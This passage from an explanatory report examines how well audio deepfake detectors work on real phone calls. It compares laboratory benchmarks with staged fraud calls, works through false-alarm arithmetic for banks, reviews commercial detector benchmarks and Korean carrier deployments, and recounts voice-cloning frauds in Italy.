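The Presented set improved detection on the staged calls more than the Augmented set did, although the Augmented set is about seven times as large. In the laboratory, the Augmented set helped more. Adding it to Base cut WavLM-LLGF's missed fakes to 16.7%, compared with 20.3% for the Presented set. A team choosing between the two sets by benchmark results would therefore have picked the one that helped less on the staged calls.

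The laboratory results also show how little an EER can reveal about performance at a low false alarm rate. WavLM-LLGF had these error rates, in percent:

| Test set | EER, Base | Missed at 1% false alarms, Base | EER, all sets | Missed at 1% false alarms, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted | 7.8 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| The same test, hidden track | 8.2 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
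| ASVspoof 5, without EnCodec | 8.2 | 46.7 | 3.8 | 33.8 |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9 | 28.0 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Pool of seven test sets | 7.1 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 15.3 |

On ASVspoof 5, a detector with an EER of 3.8% still missed a third of the fakes. Adding only the Augmented set to Base lowered the EER there from 8.2% to 5.5% but raised the missed detection rate from 46.7% to 48.4%.

The first two rows are nearly the same because the software removed non-speech frames before the detectors received the audio. The silence shortcut therefore cannot account for much of these results, or for the decline on the staged calls.

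### What bandwidth and simulated codecs leave unexplained

All the models, including those trained on Base alone, worked with audio sampled at 8 kHz. Their training also included simulated codecs, volume changes and RawBoost distortions. The Base models had therefore never relied on frequencies above 4,000 Hz, which were missing from both the laboratory tests and the staged calls. The loss of those frequencies cannot explain why the detectors did so much worse on the calls. The mere presence of a codec cannot explain it either, since the models were trained on coded speech.

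A detector can therefore cope with a narrow band and a software codec, as in the WaveFake phone simulation and similar tests, and still miss many fakes in a call. But the control does not show that the telephone channel is harmless. Delgado and colleagues do not list the codecs they simulated, which may not have closely matched those on the real lines. A real call can also include noise suppression in the handset, automatic volume control and several rounds of coding.

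Compression tests alone do not show that a detector will work on phone calls. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an EER between 0.83% and 0.94% for a RawBoost-trained detector across several audio formats and compression levels, and infers "reliable detection in scenarios such as phone banking". But the Microsoft models were also trained with RawBoost, as well as with codecs, and the Base versions were still less accurate on staged calls than in the laboratory.

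### Loudspeakers, conversation and new voices

The Presented set contains the same cloned clips as Base, with the same voices, words and synthesis tools, but played into and sent through phone calls. Its large benefit suggests that much of what the Base models lacked was training on how entering and passing through a call changes the audio. But adding the set also raises the cloned clips' share of the fakes from 6% to 29%, so the detectors also trained much more often on the output of recent voice tools. Repeating the raw clips as often, without any calls, would separate the two effects.

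Playback was harder to detect than injection. WavLM-LLGF missed 23.7% of the played-back fakes, twice the 11.8% it missed when the speech went straight into the phone. Participants chose their own tools and equipment, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but there is a good physical reason to expect a difference. If a wall reflects the loudspeaker's sound to the phone along a path one metre longer than the direct one, the echo arrives 2.9 milliseconds late, at a speed of 343 metres per second. The echo partly cancels the direct sound at 172 Hz and every 343 Hz above that, which puts nine dips between 300 and 3,400 Hz. If the echo is half as strong as the direct sound, the level varies with frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the direct sound, a range of about 9.5 decibels.

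A loudspeaker and a room can reshape the frequencies that a phone call keeps. A simulation that applies only a filter and then a codec does not reproduce these changes. Genuine calls also contain echoes, especially on speakerphone, but the echoes are much weaker when the caller speaks close to the handset.

The loudspeaker could also help a detector. In the Presented set, only synthetic speech was played through one, so a model could learn to recognise loudspeakers instead of synthesis. That might be useful to a bank, since few customers play recordings over the phone, but it would not help against injected speech. Delgado and colleagues suggest adding a separate playback detector, which would at least show which kind of evidence triggered the alert.

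Calls also differ from benchmarks in being conversations, and evidence on the effect of this comes from real calls answered by automated assistants that have nothing to do with fraud. Observe.AI runs voice agents that phone people on behalf of businesses, and sometimes a call-screening assistant picks up. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, labelled 1,000 randomly chosen examples of these outbound calls and found that an AI had answered 69.

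Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva first looked for acoustic differences, using public collections of human and synthetic speech that they had passed through one simulated phone channel. Before comparing humans with machines, they compared two human collections, S and R, on each of five measurements:

g = (median(S) − median(R)) / IQR(R)

IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. The researchers kept a measurement only if g lay between −1 and 1, because one that separates two groups of humans can't be good evidence of synthesis. Four of the five measurements failed this test, and those four varied mainly with how much of each clip contained speech. For spectral flatness, which is high for noise and low for tones, the absolute value of g was 3.95, so the two human medians were almost four IQRs apart. Putting the collections through the same simulated channel had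 not made them comparable. The fifth measurement, the average length of a stretch of speech, passed but detected no synthetic clips at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Timing worked much better. A simple classifier based on the gaps between words and the speed of speech, fitted to the production calls, gave a randomly chosen AI a higher score than a randomly chosen human about 95% of the time. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 77% of the AI voices. People pause to think and breathe, whereas a synthesised turn continues without those pauses, and a codec hardly affects timing. The Microsoft models could make little use of pauses because the software had removed them.

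The timing result rests on narrow data. Only 62 of the 481 people who answered said enough in their first turn to be scored, and all the AI voices seem to come from one call-screening product. A fraudster could also easily change the pacing, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The five hand-made acoustic measurements are far cruder than a trained network, so their failure is little evidence of how WavLM would perform. The comparison of two human groups would still be a sensible first test for any detector.

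New synthesis tools can defeat a detector even when the audio has not passed through a telephone channel. In *The Generalization Gap* (García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios Hielscher and colleagues, 2026), four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 fell close to chance on a collection of recent synthetic voices. New tools are less likely to be the whole explanation for the Microsoft result, because Base already contained clones from several recent commercial tools. It is unknown how much the participants' ten tools overlapped with those.

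### How much weight the staged calls can bear

Fraud Academy is too small to estimate these rates precisely. WavLM-LLGF's 88.2% on the 295 injected clips has a statistical uncertainty of nearly four percentage points in either direction. The small network's 89.4% is higher by three or four clips. A false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to about 11 of the 1,143 human clips, and a count as low as 6 or as high as 19 would be unsurprising by chance. The true uncertainty is larger still, since many clips come from the same participant.

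The dataset is also private, so other researchers can't test their own detectors on it or check it for shortcuts. The same people designed the staged calls and the training calls, so the staged calls may resemble the training calls more than real fraud calls would. The participants were acting, so they had no money at stake and no reason to spend a week trying voice tools until one got past the bank.

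Even so, the main comparison seems sound. The same models, at the same bandwidth, did much worse on speech from people using phones than on benchmark files, and training on real calls recovered much of the loss.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose that a bank receives 10,000 calls, ten of them with injected synthetic voices, and uses a detector as good as the best version of WavLM-LLGF. It catches 88.2% of the ten fakes, or about 9. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 genuine calls, or about 100. The share of alarms that are correct is

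p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of calls that are fake, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here it is 0.000882 / (0.000882 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

Catching more fakes would barely change this, because a detector that found all ten would still be right in only 10 of 110 alarms. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. In Fraud Academy, 0.09% of the human clips is a single clip, so the dataset is too small to show whether any detector meets such a target. Kumar and colleagues had 1,324 human clips in their acoustic test and declined to report false alarm targets below 1% for the same reason.

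Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking 109 callers an extra security question is a small inconvenience, but cutting off 100 genuine customers to stop nine fraudsters would be harder to justify.

The 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in use, because a bank has to fix its threshold in advance. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested preset thresholds on In-the-Wild, and the F₁ score fell from 91.35% to as low as 64.65%. Checking a call repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Six independent checks at 1% each would give a genuine caller a 5.9% chance of at least one, although successive checks of the same voice are not fully independent.

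Ordinary speech processing can raise the false alarm rate further. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) warn in *AUDDT* that a sensitive detector might mistake traces of real-time noise removal for manipulation. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with speech restoration, where a generative model cleans up a real person's speech. If such processing pushed the rate to 5%, the bank would have about 500 false alarms for the same nine detections.

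### Detection products

Companies already sell detectors for use on calls, but independent measurements of them on phone calls are scarce. The closest available is the *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* from the speech-evaluation company Podonos. It reports that vendors publish accuracies clustered around 99%, each based on a test set and threshold the vendor chose. Podonos instead scores all systems on the same 4,524 clips and keeps the correct answers private.

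The second round, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, covers 16 systems. The table shows the error rates of six commercial ones, and what those rates would mean for the bank in the example if they held on phone calls:

| Product | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate | False alarms in 9,990 genuine calls | Fakes caught out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 2.5% | 1.4% | 250 | 9.9 |
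| Whispeak | 2.9% | 1.7% | 290 | 9.8 |
| Aurigin AI | 1.5% | 5.0% | 150 | 9.5 |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 619 | 9.6 |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 100 | 7.7 |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 5,365 | 9.6 |

The first four have accuracies above 95%, which sounds much better than 150 to 619 false alarms, but the accuracies come from a test in which half the clips are fake. Sennhauser cites the Podonos result in *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, on Aurigin AI's website, to support running detection continuously on every call. At the measured false-alarm rate of 1.5%, about one alarm in 17 would be correct in the example.

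Podonos varied the file format of the clips but does not mention sending any through a call, so there is little reason to assume that these rates would hold on the phone. Resemble AI, the leader in this round, has also used Podonos to evaluate one of its own voice generators, though the private answers limit how much that could matter. The ranking also dates quickly. A later round covers 28 systems, 13 of them above 95%, with Neural Defend first at 99.93%.

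Vendors' own figures lack the details a bank would need. Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice enabled AI agents* reports Pindrop's claim of 99% accuracy for one product on "any digital audio file", without a false alarm rate. Resemble AI claims reliable detection over G.711, G.729, AMR-WB and Opus in *Introducing Telephony Optimized Deepfake Detection Model* (2025), but gives no error rate, test set or threshold. Modulate, by contrast, cautions in its documentation that its benchmarks do not cover speech at 8 kHz from end to end.

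South Korean carriers have gone furthest in putting detection on ordinary phones. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) reported that LG Uplus released Anti-DeepVoice in its calling app on 30 June 2025 and that its rival KT followed a month later. According to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker*, LG Uplus told reporters that voice synthesis creates abnormal high frequencies. If those frequencies lie above 4,000 Hz, a narrowband call removes them.

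LG Uplus's Anti-DeepVoice was trained on about 3,000 hours of audio from 2 million calls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. That averages 5.4 seconds per call, close to the five seconds the app is said to need to reach a verdict. The article doesn't give the number of synthetic voices among those calls or the detector's error rates.

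Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* found a claim that a Korean system that warns users of scam calls had 90% success at identifying scams, but found no figure for false alarms. If ten of 10,000 calls were scams and the system caught nine, its success rate would be 90% whether it wrongly flagged five genuine calls or five hundred.

### Frauds with and without recordings

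Recordings of actual fraud would be the best test, and researchers have collected some from online advertisements. Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) gathered 352 fraudulent videos, with 12.5 hours of synthetic speech, and 590 genuine clips for *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*. Detectors trained on standard datasets did poorly on this collection. Adding simulated noise and compression to the training data helped modestly, and adding speech from real incidents helped much more.

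That agrees with the Microsoft result, but the incident speech also introduced new voices and synthesis tools, so the gain may not come from more realistic distortion. Advertisements don't pass through a phone line either, and their makers can polish them for as long as they like.

Comparable collections of fraud calls are hard to build. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for recognising telephone fraud, uses synthetic dialogues because real fraud calls often contain private and security-sensitive material. A recording is available of one famous fake call, though its purpose was political rather than financial. In this robocall, a voice like Joe Biden's told people not to vote in a 2024 primary election. Vendors of detection software disagreed about whether AI had produced it, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice attacks are here to put detection to the real-world test*.

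The large thefts have left less evidence to examine. In early 2025, a gang imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask business owners for ransoms for supposedly kidnapped journalists. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that the oil businessman Massimo Moratti paid nearly a million euros, and that investigators traced the money to a Dutch bank account and blocked it.

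A year later, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the request by phone. The chairman had his finance department send the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Roughly €53 million was recovered.

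Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had copied the lawyer's voice with AI. The news report mentions no recording, so readers cannot tell from it which synthesis tool or codec was involved, whether the voice was played through a loudspeaker, or whether a detector would have flagged the call.

A detector in the bank's call centre would not have helped anyway, because the fraudsters called the chairman and the payment instruction came from a real person with the authority to give it. Protection against this kind of fraud would have to run on the victim's phone or network, as the Korean services do. Nearly every false alarm there would interrupt a genuine call.
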